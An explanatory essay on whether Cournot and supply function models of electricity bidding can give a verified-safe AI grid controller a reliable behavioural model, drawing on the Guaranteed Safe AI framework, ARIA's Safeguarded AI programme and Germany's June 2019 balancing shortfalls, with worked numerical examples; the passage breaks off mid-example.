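# Whether equilibrium and agent-based models of electricity markets can support verified grid safety

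## What must a verified model of the grid know about the firms that bid into it?

Electricity market models describe mathematically how much electricity power companies will offer to sell and at what price. Economists and regulators use them to study prices, mergers and market rules. The two main types are equilibrium models and agent-based simulators. In an equilibrium model, the modeller solves for a set of bids in which each firm's bid is the most profitable it can make given its rivals' bids. In an agent-based simulator, simulated firms bid repeatedly and adjust their bids by a learning rule.

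Some AI safety researchers want to go beyond testing AI systems and prove mathematically that a system will behave safely. Balancing an electricity grid is one of the jobs they have had in mind. Such a proof holds only within a mathematical model of the grid. Because what happens on a grid depends partly on what generators and traders choose to offer, the model must include those choices too, and to a stricter standard than economists usually need. A model that gets average prices right can be useful to a regulator and still be wrong in the few hours when the grid comes close to failing.

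### Balance, reserve and bids

Power lines store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. When generation falls short, the frequency of the alternating current drops below its target (50 Hz in Europe). Small deviations are normal, but a large one can end in a blackout. The system operator is the company responsible for preventing this. Its main protection is reserve, which is capacity it can call on at short notice when a plant fails or a forecast turns out wrong.

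In many markets the operator uses bids to decide which plants run. A bid (or offer) lists the quantities a firm will supply and the price it will accept for each. The operator starts with the cheapest bids, works upwards until it has covered demand, and instructs those plants to run. Usually every accepted plant earns the price of the most expensive bid accepted.

In a toy system, three firms each own a 400 MW plant. Customers use 900 MW, and the operator requires at least 200 MW of the offered capacity to remain unused as reserve. If the firms offer all their capacity, the reserve is 1,200 − 900 = 300 MW, so the operator can tolerate at most 100 MW of missing offers in total. If one firm offers only 250 MW, it withholds 150 MW and the reserve falls to 150 MW. This violates the requirement even though no plant has broken down and the demand forecast was right.

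The same system can illustrate why firms bid as they do. Suppose each firm has a marginal cost of €50, the cost of producing one more megawatt-hour, and the market has a price cap of €500. Two of the firms offer all their power at €50. That leaves 100 MW of demand that only the third firm can serve. This is its residual demand, which is total demand minus what all other suppliers offer at each price. Since customers buy the same amount at any price, the third firm does best by asking for €500. It sells 100 MW at a margin of €450 and makes a profit of €45,000 an hour, whereas it would make no profit by asking for €50. Its rivals now receive €500 for all their output and cannot do better either. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no firm can gain by changing only its own.

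A forward contract, a sale at a price fixed in advance, can remove a firm's incentive to raise the market price. Say the third firm has already sold 100 MW forward at €60. If it drives the market price to €500, it still makes €450 on each megawatt-hour it sells in the market, but it loses €440 on each one it owes under the contract. It ends with €1,000 an hour, the same as it would have made at a market price of €50. With 200 MW sold forward, it would lose €43,000 an hour at the high price. Two firms with identical plants may bid in opposite ways because of contracts that an outsider cannot see.

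In the €500 case, the price is ten times cost, but the firms offer all 1,200 MW and the reserve rule holds. If every firm instead asks €50 and one holds back 150 MW for a neighbouring market that might pay more, the remaining 1,050 MW still cover demand. The price stays at €50, as a simple competitive model would predict, but the reserve rule fails. A model can therefore be badly wrong about price and right about safety, or the reverse. A good fit to prices is some evidence that the model represents the firms correctly, but it doesn't measure its error about safety.

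### What the proof requires

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a three-part scheme for such proofs. The world model is a mathematical description of the AI system's surroundings and how its actions change them. The safety specification is a precise statement of what must not happen. The verifier proves that the specification holds in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. For the toy grid, the specification would be "reserve never falls below 200 MW". The world model would contain the plants, wires, demand, and a behavioural model, which describes what market participants will offer.

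Under their definition, the world model should include every potential effect of the AI system and its environment that bears on the specification, and should err on the side of caution where feasible. In practice, the model must include all events that could happen, even if it also includes some that could not. A behavioural model that omits the 250 MW offer fails this test, even if it performs well on ordinary days.

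The model must also account for the "effects of the AI system" on how firms bid. Firms will learn how an AI controller dispatches plants and adjust their bids, so data from before the controller was introduced may no longer describe their behavior. Dalrymple and colleagues argue similarly that a million safe test miles are weak evidence for self-driving cars if human drivers later get used to the cars and start driving more aggressively around them. They use the example to argue against relying on tests alone, but it applies equally to a world model fitted to past bids.

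They rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would give if it worked. A black-box simulator trained on data is at level 1, causal models fully audited by human experts are at level 3, and models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law are at level 4. One system can mix levels, with a strong model of its engineering and a weaker one of its dealings with people, and they accept that social phenomena can't be treated with the most rigour. That seems right for a grid, since we have much better theory for transformers than for traders. But reserve in the toy system is offers minus load, so a flawless model of the wires can't make up for a poor model of the offers.

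Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough. They reply that any strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down. They add that if nobody can model a system well enough to guarantee a property, then presumably nobody can guarantee it by other means. This is a fair defence of the scheme, but it leaves open whether the guarantee is available for a grid with strategic bidders.

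The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, set up a programme to try the approach. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI meant to keep another AI within agreed limits. It listed balancing electricity grids first among possible early demonstrations. It also required teams of humans to audit the mathematical models, since the whole certificate would depend on them.

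The £59m programme has since moved its applications work to cybersecurity and dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications (those in which software controls physical equipment), according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained the change by saying that recent models had improved faster than he expected and that feedback comes much faster in information technology. Ammann's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), still lists grid balancing among the uses that organisations might adopt if the tools succeed, though the programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA moved its demonstrations before establishing whether electricity bidders can be modelled, so the move is not evidence that modelling them is impossible.

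Existing first-phase projects were to run to completion. One of them, the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, concerns the grid. It deals with electric cars, heat pumps and household batteries, which together could provide as much flexibility as several large power plants. One central computer can't direct so many devices, so researchers have turned to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many AI agents learn by trial and error alongside one another. The project team blames the lack of safety guarantees for the industry's reluctance to use these methods.

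### Germany, June 2019

Traders' choices have already put a real grid under strain. On 6, 12 and 25 June 2019 the German system ran far short of power, although the country had no shortage of generation at the time. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Beschluss Az. BK6-19-217* (2019), a decision on pricing rules, gives the regulator's account. The shortfall peaked on 12 June at about 9,700 MW, more than three times the 2,898 MW of reserve the operators were holding. They used all of the reserve, cut off industrial customers who had agreed to interruptions, bought power on the exchange and drew on help from other European operators.

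The German market relies less on central dispatch than the toy system does. Traders and suppliers keep accounts called balancing groups, and the party responsible for each account must by law match the energy going in with the energy coming out in every quarter-hour. If an account is short, the operators supply the missing energy and charge the imbalance price for it. This arrangement depends on the price being high enough to deter shortfalls. Under the old formula, the price could not fall below the average price of hourly contracts on the exchange, and it included a surcharge when the operators had called on more than 80 per cent of their reserve.

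On 12 June the formula set the imbalance price too low. For the quarter-hour from 11:45 to 12:00, the price was €376.57 per megawatt-hour, including the surcharge, while power for the same quarter-hour traded at up to €1,300 on the exchange. The floor did not raise the imbalance price because the hourly average was only €114.05. At the top exchange price, a trader who was short saved about €923 per megawatt-hour by not buying, and one who sold power that did not exist could make the same amount. Traders did not need luck to do this since, as the Bundesnetzagentur noted, they could forecast the imbalance price fairly well, and such forecasts were on sale.

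It is harder to tell how much of the shortfall was deliberate. In their first analysis, *Systembilanzabweichung 06.06.19, 12.06.19, 25/26.06.19* (2019), the four grid operators attributed much of the trouble on the first two days to bad wind forecasts during thundery weather. They found no such errors for 25 June and considered trading behaviour decisive. The federal government, answering a parliamentary question in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Gefährdung der Versorgungssicherheit durch Engpässe in der Stromerzeugung* (2019), ruled out forecast errors by renewable generators as the explanation and noted that 7 GW of capacity and flexible demand was still available on 25 June. The regulator concluded that forecast errors alone could not explain the size and length of the shortfalls, and that the faulty incentive was one cause.

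Findings against particular companies followed slowly. In April 2020 the Bundesnetzagentur (2020) concluded that five companies had failed to manage their balancing groups properly, in some cases by registering energy in their forecasts that they did not have. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Market manipulation in the wholesale energy market in connection with imbalances* (2020) reports that the regulator examined more than a hundred million pieces of data, identified 21 suspicious trading situations and opened proceedings against three firms. More than two years after the events, its *Fines for manipulation of wholesale energy market* (2021) announced fines of €200,000 for Energi Danmark and €175,000 for Optimax Energy, for offering electricity that they neither had nor intended to procure. Both fines were still open to appeal.

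To capture these three days, a world model built in May 2019 would have needed to represent the gap between what firms had sold and what they would deliver, which arose between the exchange and the settlement of accounts. A model of power stations and demand would have shown plenty of capacity. A bidding model fitted to day-ahead prices (those for power sold the day before delivery) would probably have shown nothing odd either, since the government described those prices as moderate. A behavioural model that treats every accepted offer as real power cannot represent the gap. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Beschluss Az. BK6-19-552* (2020) has since changed firms' incentives by tying the imbalance price more closely to the exchange, so a model fitted to their earlier behaviour would need to be refitted.

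### Prediction, probability or a set

A behavioural model could give a verifier a prediction of the bid, a probability distribution over bids with a known error, or a set that is certain to contain the bid. Each supports a different kind of proof. In the toy system, suppose two firms reliably offer their full 400 MW and only the third firm's offer is in doubt. If it offers *x* megawatts, the margin is *x* − 100, so the reserve rule holds exactly when *x* is at least 300.

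A model that predicts a firm's bid supplies a single number, say 400 MW. The verifier can then prove that the margin will be 300 MW if the firm offers 400 MW. If the firm offers 250 MW, the proof is still valid but useless. High average accuracy does not solve this problem. A model could be exactly right in every hour of the year except 20, and 150 MW too high in those. Its average error would be only about a third of a megawatt, but the reserve rule would fail in all 20 hours. A guaranteed limit on the error would help. If the prediction is 400 MW and is never more than 100 MW too high, the verifier can prove that the reserve rule holds. But the modeller has then supplied a set of possible bids, 300 MW or more, and the proof relies on that set rather than on the prediction.

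If the model gives a probability distribution over the firm's offers, the verifier can prove an upper bound on the probability that the rule will fail. That bound must include the model's error. Suppose the rule fails only if the firm offers less than 300 MW, the model gives this a probability *p*, and the true probability of any event differs from the model's by at most δ. Then the probability of failure is at most *p* + δ. If *p* is 0.01% and δ is 1%, the bound is 1.01%, and nearly all of it comes from the possible error in the model of the firm. For rare events, δ usually contributes more to the bound than *p* does.

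This gets worse the longer the guarantee must last. Dalrymple and colleagues give the simple case of a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system proved safe in the model is then safe in reality for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound requires ε to hold at each step whatever happened in earlier steps, and the three bad days in June 2019 are a warning that it may not. With hourly steps and an ε of one in ten thousand, the guaranteed probability of safety over a year (8,760 hours) is about 42 per cent. Raising it to 99 per cent requires a model that is wrong in only about one hour per century. The formula is pessimistic, since many modelling errors do no harm. Even so, supporting such an error rate by observation alone, at 95 per cent confidence, would take roughly 300 years of hourly data without an error, from a market that did not change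 in that time.

A behaviour set is a set of possible bids over which the verifier proves the property, and it needs no probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour the same way, which they call nondeterminism. The world model lists everything a person might do, and the verifier has to prove safety for every item on the list. If the third firm's offer is certain to lie between 300 and 400 MW, the reserve rule holds without exception, and nobody needs to know why the firm bids as it does.

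It is hard to find a set that is certain to contain what the firms will do and is still small enough to be useful. The range 0 to 400 MW is certainly correct for a 400 MW plant, but at zero the other two firms cannot cover the load, let alone the reserve. The limits also have to work for all the firms together. If each of the three might hold back 50 MW, the total could reach 150 MW and the proof fails. The rule can tolerate at most about 33 MW each. The market's own rules are the natural place to look for a justification for a floor that high, but firms do not always obey them. In June 2019, some German firms did not keep their accounts balanced, although they had a legal duty to do so. A set that assumed they would comply would have excluded what they did.

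## How do Cournot and supply function models derive bids from costs?

Market rules and the profit motive both narrow down what a firm might offer. If a firm bids to make as much money as it can, a modeller who knows its costs, rivals and customers can work out its bid. Modellers use Cournot and supply function models to do this. In a Cournot model each firm chooses a quantity to produce, while in a supply function model it chooses a schedule of quantities and prices, which is closer to what electricity firms submit.

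A small market with three identical firms illustrates both models. Each firm runs its cheapest plants first, so each extra megawatt costs more than the one before. A firm producing *q* megawatts has a marginal cost of 20 + 0.1*q* dollars, which is $20 for the first megawatt and $60 for the 400th. Customers will buy a total of *Q* megawatts at a price of *P* = 200 − 0.1*Q* (the inverse demand), so each extra dollar on the price cuts demand by 10 MW.

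Firms that took the price as given would each produce until marginal cost reached the price. Each makes a third of the total, so *Q* = 3*q* and 200 − 0.3*q* = 20 + 0.1*q*. Each firm then produces 450 MW, and the competitive price is $65.

### Choosing a quantity

A Cournot firm knows that its own output moves the price. It takes its rivals' output as fixed and weighs up one more megawatt. On that megawatt it gains the price minus the marginal cost. But the extra output also pushes the price down by $0.10, and the firm loses that amount on everything it sells. It should expand until the gain and the loss are equal:

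*P* − *C*′(*q*) = *m* × *q*

Here *C*′(*q*) is the marginal cost and *m* is the slope of inverse demand, written as a positive number. This is a first-order condition, meaning that at the most profitable output a small change in either direction leaves profit unchanged. The right-hand side grows with *q*, so a large firm has more reason to withhold output than a small one. Willems, Rumiantseva and Weigt, in *Cournot versus Supply Functions*, give the same rule in percentages. A firm's markup, as a share of the price, equals its market share divided by the elasticity of demand (the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1 per cent).

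In the example the condition becomes

(200 − 0.3*q*) − (20 + 0.1*q*) = 0.1*q*

so 180 = 0.5*q*. Each firm produces 360 MW and the price is $92. Marginal cost is $56, and the $36 margin is 0.1 × 360, as it should be. Each firm produces 90 MW less than it would under competition.

### Selling in advance

If a firm has sold *x* megawatts forward, only the remaining *q* − *x* are exposed to the market price, so the condition changes in one place:

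*P* − *C*′(*q*) = *m* × (*q* − *x*)

If each firm has sold 200 MW forward, the right-hand side becomes 0.1*q* − 20, so 200 = 0.5*q*. Each firm then produces 400 MW, and the price falls from $92 to $80.

Allaz and Vila (1993), in *Cournot Competition, Forward Markets and Efficiency*, showed that two Cournot firms will sign forward contracts even though these lower their own prices, which leaves the firms worse off and consumers better off. As the number of rounds of forward trading grows, the price approaches the competitive price. Bushnell (2005), in *Oligopoly Equilibria in Electricity Contract Markets*, extended the result to any number of firms with rising marginal costs. Under his formula, each of the three firms here would choose to sell 200 MW forward in a single round.

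With no contracts, each firm makes $19,440 an hour. Suppose one firm sells 200 MW forward, its rivals know about it, and buyers pay the market price, which they correctly foresee. The firm is now committed to producing more, so its rivals cut back to 340 MW each while it produces 440 MW. The price drops to $88, but the firm makes $20,240 because it has taken sales from the others. Each rival has the same incentive to sell forward, and when all three do, each makes $16,000.

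This argument requires the contracts to be public. A confidential contract still changes the seller's own bid, but it can't lead rivals to reduce their output. Bushnell points out that risk-neutral firms would then prefer not to sign one. He also notes that other theorists have found that forward contracts can weaken competition when firms with differentiated products compete on price. The theory therefore gives a clear account of how a known contract changes a Cournot firm's output, but a much less certain one of how many contracts there will be. Real firms also sign them to reduce risk, or because a regulator requires it. A modeller usually has to get the contracted quantity from outside the model.

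### Choosing a schedule

Electricity firms usually submit their offers before anyone knows exactly what demand will be, and one set of offers may have to last all day. In the old British market, it had to cover 48 half-hours (Holmberg and Newbery, 2010, *The supply function equilibrium and its policy implications for wholesale electricity auctions*). *Equilibrium Predictions in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Genc, 2010) explains that if demand were certain, a firm could do as well by naming one price or one quantity. When demand is uncertain, a schedule of prices and quantities is better because the firm can sell a different amount at a different price for each level of demand. *Supply Function Equilibria in Oligopoly under Uncertainty* (Klemperer and Meyer, 1989) derives the schedules firms would choose.

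Newbery (2008), in *Analytic Solutions for Supply Function Equilibria*, sets out the derivation. Write *D*(*P*) for total demand and *S*(*P*) for everything the firm's rivals offer at price *P*. The firm sells its residual demand, *R*(*P*) = *D*(*P*) − *S*(*P*), and its profit is *P* × *R*(*P*) − *C*(*R*(*P*)), where *C* is its total cost. If the price goes up by a dollar, the firm earns a dollar more on each of its *q* megawatts. But it loses some sales, partly because customers buy less and partly because rivals' schedules call for them to produce more. Each lost megawatt would have earned *P* − *C*′(*q*). Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

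*q* = (*P* − *C*′(*q*)) × (*S*′(*P*) − *D*′(*P*))

where *S*′ is the slope of the rivals' combined supply and *D*′ the slope of demand. *D*′ is negative, so subtracting it adds to the total. In the example it is −10.

If rivals offer a fixed quantity whatever the price, *S*′ is zero and this is the Cournot condition. If they would supply any amount for a fraction of a dollar more, *S*′ is very large and the margin is close to zero. Supply function equilibria lie between these two cases. There can be many of them, and the linear one is the easiest to calculate.

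Suppose each firm offers *q* = β(*P* − 20), where β is the number of extra megawatts it supplies for each extra dollar. Its margin is then (*P* − 20)(1 − 0.1β). Its two rivals' combined slope is 2β, so the condition reads

β(*P* − 20) = (*P* − 20)(1 − 0.1β)(2β + 10)

The factor *P* − 20 cancels, and multiplying out what remains gives β = β + 10 − 0.2β². So β² is 50 and β is about 7.07 MW per dollar. Supply equals demand when 3 × 7.07 × (*P* − 20) = 2,000 − 10*P*. The price is then about $77.7, and each firm produces about 408 MW.

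The price is lower than in the Cournot model because a firm loses more sales when it raises the price. A Cournot firm expects customers to buy 10 MW less for each dollar it adds. A firm whose rivals bid supply schedules expects to lose that 10 MW and another 14 MW to its rivals, who sell more as the price rises.

Because that factor cancels, one schedule can also suit many levels of demand. If customers want 1,000 MW less at every price, as they might at night, the demand line moves sideways but keeps its slope, so the same β still solves the condition. The price falls to about $45.6 and each firm sells about 181 MW. No firm would have made a different offer had it known demand in advance, so firms don't need to know how likely each level of demand is.

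*Competition in the British Electricity Spot Market* (Green and Newbery, 1992) applied the supply function model to electricity. It replaced random demand with demand that changed predictably over the day, which leads to the same equations. The model predicted high markups in the newly privatised industry, which two companies dominated, although many people expected fierce competition between them. It predicted better results if the government split the generators into five firms.

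*Theory and Application of Linear Supply Function Equilibrium in Electricity Markets* (Baldick, Grant and Kahn, 2004) extends the straight-line version to firms with different costs and capacity limits, and to small competitors that take the price as given. Newbery objects that joining straight segments makes the problem easier to solve but is unlikely to give the most profitable schedules. The simple symmetric case is better established. An older derivation by Turnbull gave a different answer from Klemperer and Meyer's, but *Resolving the friction between Turnbull’s (1983) and Klemperer-Meyer’s (1989) Nash equilibria* (2026) traces the difference to a mathematical error and finds that the two derivations agree once it is corrected.

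Forward contracts enter a supply function model in the same way as before, with *q* − *x* in place of *q*. A firm that has sold 200 MW forward offers that amount at its marginal cost of $40. It bids above marginal cost for larger amounts and below marginal cost for smaller ones, because a firm that produces less than 200 MW has to buy power to meet its contracts and so wants a low price. It would offer 100 MW at about $26, although the 100th megawatt costs $30 to produce. If all three firms have such contracts, the price is about $72.

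| Model | Output of each firm (MW) | Marginal cost ($) | Price ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 450 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| Supply function, 200 MW sold forward | 427 | 62.7 | 72.0 |
| Supply function, no contracts | 408 | 60.8 | 77.7 |
| Cournot, 200 MW sold forward | 400 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| Cournot, no contracts | 360 | 56.0 | 92.0 |

The power that firms don't sell also matters for grid safety. Suppose each firm owns 500 MW of plant. In the Cournot equilibrium with no contracts, each firm leaves 140 MW idle, and the model doesn't specify whether the operator could call on that capacity at a higher price. In a supply function model, the firm's schedule specifies how much it offers at higher prices. If the schedule extends to full capacity, each firm offers all 500 MW once the price reaches about $91.

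Newbery reports a stronger result, due to Holmberg, for firms with the same constant marginal cost, customers who don't respond to price, a price cap, and some chance that capacity runs out. In equilibrium, these firms raise the price but still offer all their capacity. A verifier that used this as its behavioural model would rule out shortages caused by withholding, and would have ruled out the 250 MW offer in the earlier toy system. That offer made sense only because the firm could also sell into a neighbouring market, and Holmberg's result doesn't include one.

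### What the modeller has to know

Both models need each firm's costs, available capacity and contracts, and how demand responds to price. A supply function model also needs the range over which demand can vary while the offer is in force, and often the price cap, because these help determine which schedules are possible.

The cost of burning fuel is the easiest of these to estimate. Sioshansi and Oren, in *How Good are Supply Function Equilibrium Models*, estimated it for the Texas balancing market of 2002 and 2003, where generators adjusted their output at short notice. They multiplied each plant's heat rate (the fuel it burns per megawatt-hour) by the fuel price, then added emission charges and maintenance costs. They reasoned that rival generators could make the same estimates, since academics could.

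Outages are harder for an outsider to follow. Sioshansi and Oren had access to the Texas operator's outage records. Rivals can learn something from the brief dip in grid frequency when a large plant stops, and some companies sell live information about which plants are running. A firm still knows first when its own plant has a problem. A verifier working in advance also has to allow for failures that nobody has recorded yet.

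Contract positions are normally private, but researchers can estimate them by finding the quantity at which a firm's offer crosses its marginal cost, which in theory equals the contracted quantity. This works only if the firm already bids as the theory predicts, so Sioshansi and Oren could not use it to test the theory. They instead used the production schedule that each firm filed the day before, assuming that firms schedule what they have contracted to deliver. That is reasonable, but it is still an assumption about how firms behave.

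Many modellers adjust the contract quantity until the predicted prices match the real ones. Willems and colleagues note that a Cournot model can produce anything from the competitive price to the full Cournot price in this way. In the three-firm market, each megawatt that every firm sells forward lowers the Cournot price by 6 cents, from $92 with no contracts to $65 with 450 MW each. Without contracts, the supply function model predicts a price of $77.7. The Cournot model predicts the same price and output if each firm has sold about 239 MW forward, so a modeller could not distinguish between the two models using prices at that one level of demand.

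The two models' predictions diverge when demand rises. If customers want 1,000 MW more at every price and the contracts stay the same, the supply function model predicts a price of about $110 and the Cournot model about $118. Their predictions of total output differ by 80 MW. That is a small error in a 1,900 MW market, but it would have used up most of the 100 MW margin in the earlier toy system.

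The response of demand to price matters even more in a Cournot model. Holmberg and Newbery cite estimates of short-run elasticity from 0.05 to 0.4. In the three-firm market, tilting the demand line around the competitive point changes the elasticity but keeps the competitive price at $65. With no contracts, the Cournot price rises from about $99 at an elasticity of 0.4 to about $382 at 0.05. The straight-line supply function price rises only from about $80 to $101, because rivals' schedules still limit what a firm can gain by raising the price.

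Hydroelectric plants and batteries have an opportunity cost that isn't part of fuel costs. A hydroelectric plant pays nothing for its water, but a megawatt-hour sold now is one it can't sell later, perhaps at a better price. For both, the opportunity cost depends on what the owner expects. Sioshansi and Oren left hydroelectric, wind and solar plants out of their cost curves because their availability was hard to estimate. These plants made up under 5 per cent of Texan capacity at the time, so the omission probably did little harm, but it would matter much more in a system that relies on them.

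*Bidding strategies for energy storage players in 100% renewable electricity market* (2025) uses a Cournot model in which storage operators choose how much to charge and discharge in each hour of the next day, taking their rivals' choices as given. Generation costs almost nothing, so the value of stored energy comes from price differences between hours. The model assumes that every operator has perfect foresight. This common assumption lets the modeller calculate the opportunity cost of using stored energy, but real operators rely on forecasts that outsiders can't see. The paper describes its results as stylised and states that forecast errors would change their size.

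### What the models leave out

Start-up costs are the most obvious omission from the marginal cost curves used above. If a plant costs $10,000 to start and will produce only 200 MWh before it stops again, its owner needs $50/MWh on top of the fuel cost to break even. Holmberg and Newbery say that market analysts normally neglect start-up costs, although the programs that schedule plants include them. So a verifier that joined a standard bidding model to an operator's scheduling model would count start-up costs when scheduling plants but not when modeling their bids.

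Plants also take time to change their output, so what they can produce in one hour depends on what they produced in the hour before. *Impact of Ramping Constraints on Electricity Market Outcomes* (2026) compares a competitive market with markets in which one producer or one consumer bids strategically. When net load (demand minus wind and solar output) jumps suddenly, strategic bidding before the jump can change the price after it, and vice versa, even if the bidder behaves competitively in the period when the price changes. Sioshansi and Oren had to ignore these ramping limits because they lacked data.

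The standard models also leave out repeated play. In them, a firm makes its best bid each time, whatever happened the day before. Texan generators met in the same market every hour, so they had many chances to learn how their rivals bid, which could bring them closer to the equilibrium. They could also keep prices above the equilibrium without any agreement, by punishing any rival who undercut the others. Repetition can therefore make the one-day prediction more or less accurate. Sioshansi and Oren did not think the Texan firms were colluding.

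Most of these models also cover a single market, while a generator may sell a day ahead, sell again close to delivery and offer reserve to the operator. A model with only one price cannot represent the gap between exchange and imbalance prices that mattered in Germany in June 2019. Some work does link the stages. *Virtual Trading in Multi-Settlement Electricity Markets* (2025), for instance, derives supply function equilibria for the real-time stage of such a market, with renewable suppliers who all follow the same schedule until each reaches its own limit.

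Fear of regulators can also keep a firm from raising prices. TXU owned about 22 per cent of Texan generating capacity and was often in a position to set the balancing price at its $1,000 cap. Sioshansi and Oren suggest that it refrained partly because a price that high would have set off an investigation. The regulator had already arranged to name companies whose bids went beyond a certain price. Their other explanation is that TXU's retail arm had 2.9 million customers on frozen tariffs and would have lost money when wholesale prices rose. Modellers can easily include the frozen tariffs as a kind of forward contract. To include the fear of an investigation, they would need a figure for how strong it was, and that figure could change after an election or a scandal.

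Modellers can, however, add the power lines that these models leave out, more easily in a Cournot model than in a supply function model. In a Cournot model, each rival's output is a fixed number at a known place on the network, so the modeller can add the lines' limits to the firms' first-order conditions and solve them together. Willems and colleagues recommend Cournot models for short-term analysis largely because these models can include such details.

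In a supply function model without line limits, one schedule can suit every level of demand, because the demand curve shifts sideways and the slopes that firms face stay the same. On a network, a line can fill up. Distant rivals can then no longer respond to a higher price, and the slope that a firm faces changes suddenly. Demand can also rise in one town while it falls in another. Holmberg and Newbery describe work by Wilson on this case, in which generally no single schedule is best for every outcome. Firms have to choose the schedule that is best on average, so the modeller needs to know the probability of each pattern of demand. A safety proof would need both the line limits and the offers that firms make above the market price. A Cournot model handles line limits more easily, but it gives only a quantity for each firm, not its offers at higher prices.

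## What can be verified when a model has several equilibria, or none?

The supply function price of $77.7 in the three-firm market came from the straight-line schedule, but the same firms, costs and customers allow infinitely many other equilibria. With two identical rivals, each firm's condition is

*q* = (*P* − 20 − 0.1*q*) × (2*q*′ + 10)

where *q*′ is the slope of each firm's schedule. For any given price and quantity, the condition determines the slope at that point, but it doesn't determine the quantity. A modeller can start from many different points and trace a different schedule through each.

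Some of these curves are ruled out because a firm may not offer less as the price rises. Newbery shows that a valid schedule has to stay between the competitive outcome and the Cournot outcome. If the demand line used so far is the highest that can occur, the price at that peak can be anything from the competitive $65 to the Cournot $92, and total output anything from 1,350 MW down to 1,080 MW. All the schedules start at $20 and spread apart as demand rises, so the model's predictions are least precise when the system is under the most strain.

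The range is wide because firms' expectations can be self-fulfilling. A firm that expects its rivals' offers to respond strongly to price does best to make a responsive offer itself, and one that expects rigid offers does best to make a rigid one.

### Narrowing the range

*Supply Function Equilibria in Oligopoly under Uncertainty* finds an "enormous multiplicity" of equilibria when demand is certain and far fewer when it is uncertain, because a schedule then has to be the best one at every level of demand that might occur. If demand were unbounded, only the straight line would be an equilibrium in the three-firm market, because every other curve would run into one of the two limits. Real demand is bounded, so other curves can also be equilibria.

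Experimenters have met the same problem. In *Competition with Forward Contracts*, Brandts, Pezanis-Christou and Schram (2003) had students act as electricity producers. They kept demand certain to isolate the effect of forward trading, but this left them with no clear theoretical prediction for the supply function markets, so they also ran Cournot markets as a benchmark. Forward trading lowered prices in both. A theory with many equilibria can therefore still be right about the direction of a change, but setting a reserve rule requires a level.

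The best-known way to get a single equilibrium is to include capacity limits. In *Unique Supply Function Equilibrium with Capacity Constraints*, Holmberg (2008) proves that identical firms have exactly one symmetric equilibrium under the same assumptions as his result on withholding, including a price cap and some chance that capacity runs out.

The first toy system, with three 400 MW plants, a marginal cost of €50 and a cap of €500, shows why. Assume demand is uncertain and sometimes exceeds 1,200 MW. The firms' condition becomes *q* = (*P* − 50) × 2*q*′, which *P* = 50 + *k* × *q*² solves for any positive *k*. Only the solution that reaches 400 MW exactly at €500 can be an equilibrium. If the schedules reached full capacity at €400, a firm could ask €500 for its last few megawatts and lose almost no sales, because its rivals would have nothing left to offer. If all the firms held a block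 of power back until €500, any of them could sell more of its block by asking a cent less. The schedule is therefore *P* = 50 + 450 × (*q*/400)², and when demand is 900 MW the price is about €303.

This prediction is sharp, but it depends on a rare event. Holmberg and Newbery point out that even an arbitrarily small chance of a shortage can single out one equilibrium. They estimate roughly, and with what they call great uncertainty, that in Britain in 1990–95 the chance of a shortage in any half-hour was about 0.1 per cent with 10 per cent spare capacity, and fell about a hundredfold for each further 10 per cent. With 30 per cent spare capacity, a shortage would come about once in 570 years. In theory, the possibility of that shortage determines how firms bid even on ordinary days, but it is hard to believe that traders work this out. Verification also becomes circular, because a proof that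 an AI controller would never let demand reach capacity would remove one of the conditions that made the firms' bids predictable.

Other features of a market narrow the range of equilibria without reducing it to one. In Newbery's figures for England and Wales in 1990, the possible schedules lie much closer together with five firms than with two. A pivotal supplier, one whose rivals can't meet demand without it, also rules out some equilibria. Genc describes work with Reynolds in which pivotal suppliers eliminate the most competitive equilibria, and more of them as spare capacity shrinks. A large firm would abandon a low-price equilibrium if it could raise the price to the cap by itself.

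Economists have also tried to rule out unstable equilibria. Baldick and Hogan argued that schedules with higher prices than the straight-line one are unstable because, if all the firms drift from such a schedule toward a straight line, each firm's best reply takes it further from the original schedule. Newbery objects that this result depends on the kind of drift they chose. A firm that raises its offers might be inviting the others to join it at a more profitable equilibrium, and they might accept. The definition of equilibrium can't settle this disagreement because it doesn't cover how firms reach an equilibrium.

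The modeller therefore has to choose an equilibrium, and the choice affects the forecast. Genc suggests that Green and Newbery overpredicted British prices partly because they chose the most profitable equilibrium.

Anderson (2011), in *Supply Function Equilibria Always Exist*, constructs a market of two firms with different costs in which no pair of supply schedules is best for both firms at every level of demand. The market still has an equilibrium, and he proves that one exists for two firms under fairly general conditions, though his model leaves out the network. But in his example one firm stops adding output over a range of prices, and where that range lies depends on how likely each level of demand is. To locate it, a modeller would have to know what the firms believe about demand as well as what they pay for fuel.

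Anderson's conditions apply only between the lowest and highest prices at which the market might clear. Reserve consists of offers above the clearing price, so on the tightest day the model allows, the firms' first-order conditions don't determine the reserve offers. Holmberg avoids this gap by assuming that demand can exhaust capacity, which means any megawatt might be dispatched.

### Two towns and a line

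A Cournot model of a single market usually has one equilibrium, but adding power lines to the model can leave it with none. For example, suppose two towns each have one firm with zero marginal cost, and the price in each town is 100 − 0.1 × (megawatts consumed). With no line between the towns, each firm is a monopolist that sells 500 MW at $50 and makes $25,000 an hour. If a large line joins them, the operator moves power from the cheaper town to the more expensive one until the prices are equal. The firms then compete as Cournot rivals, and each produces 667 MW at a price of $33.3 and makes $22,222 an hour.

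Now suppose the line carries only 50 MW. If one firm stays at 667 MW, the other can cut its output to 475 MW. Imports then fill the line, so the second firm faces no competition for the rest of its town's demand. The price there is $47.5 and the firm makes $22,562, slightly more than before. The first firm's best reply is to cut its output to 575 MW, which is just enough to keep the line full. But then the second firm does best by expanding to 675 MW and filling the line in the other direction. The first firm responds by cutting to 475 MW, and the cycle starts again with the roles reversed.

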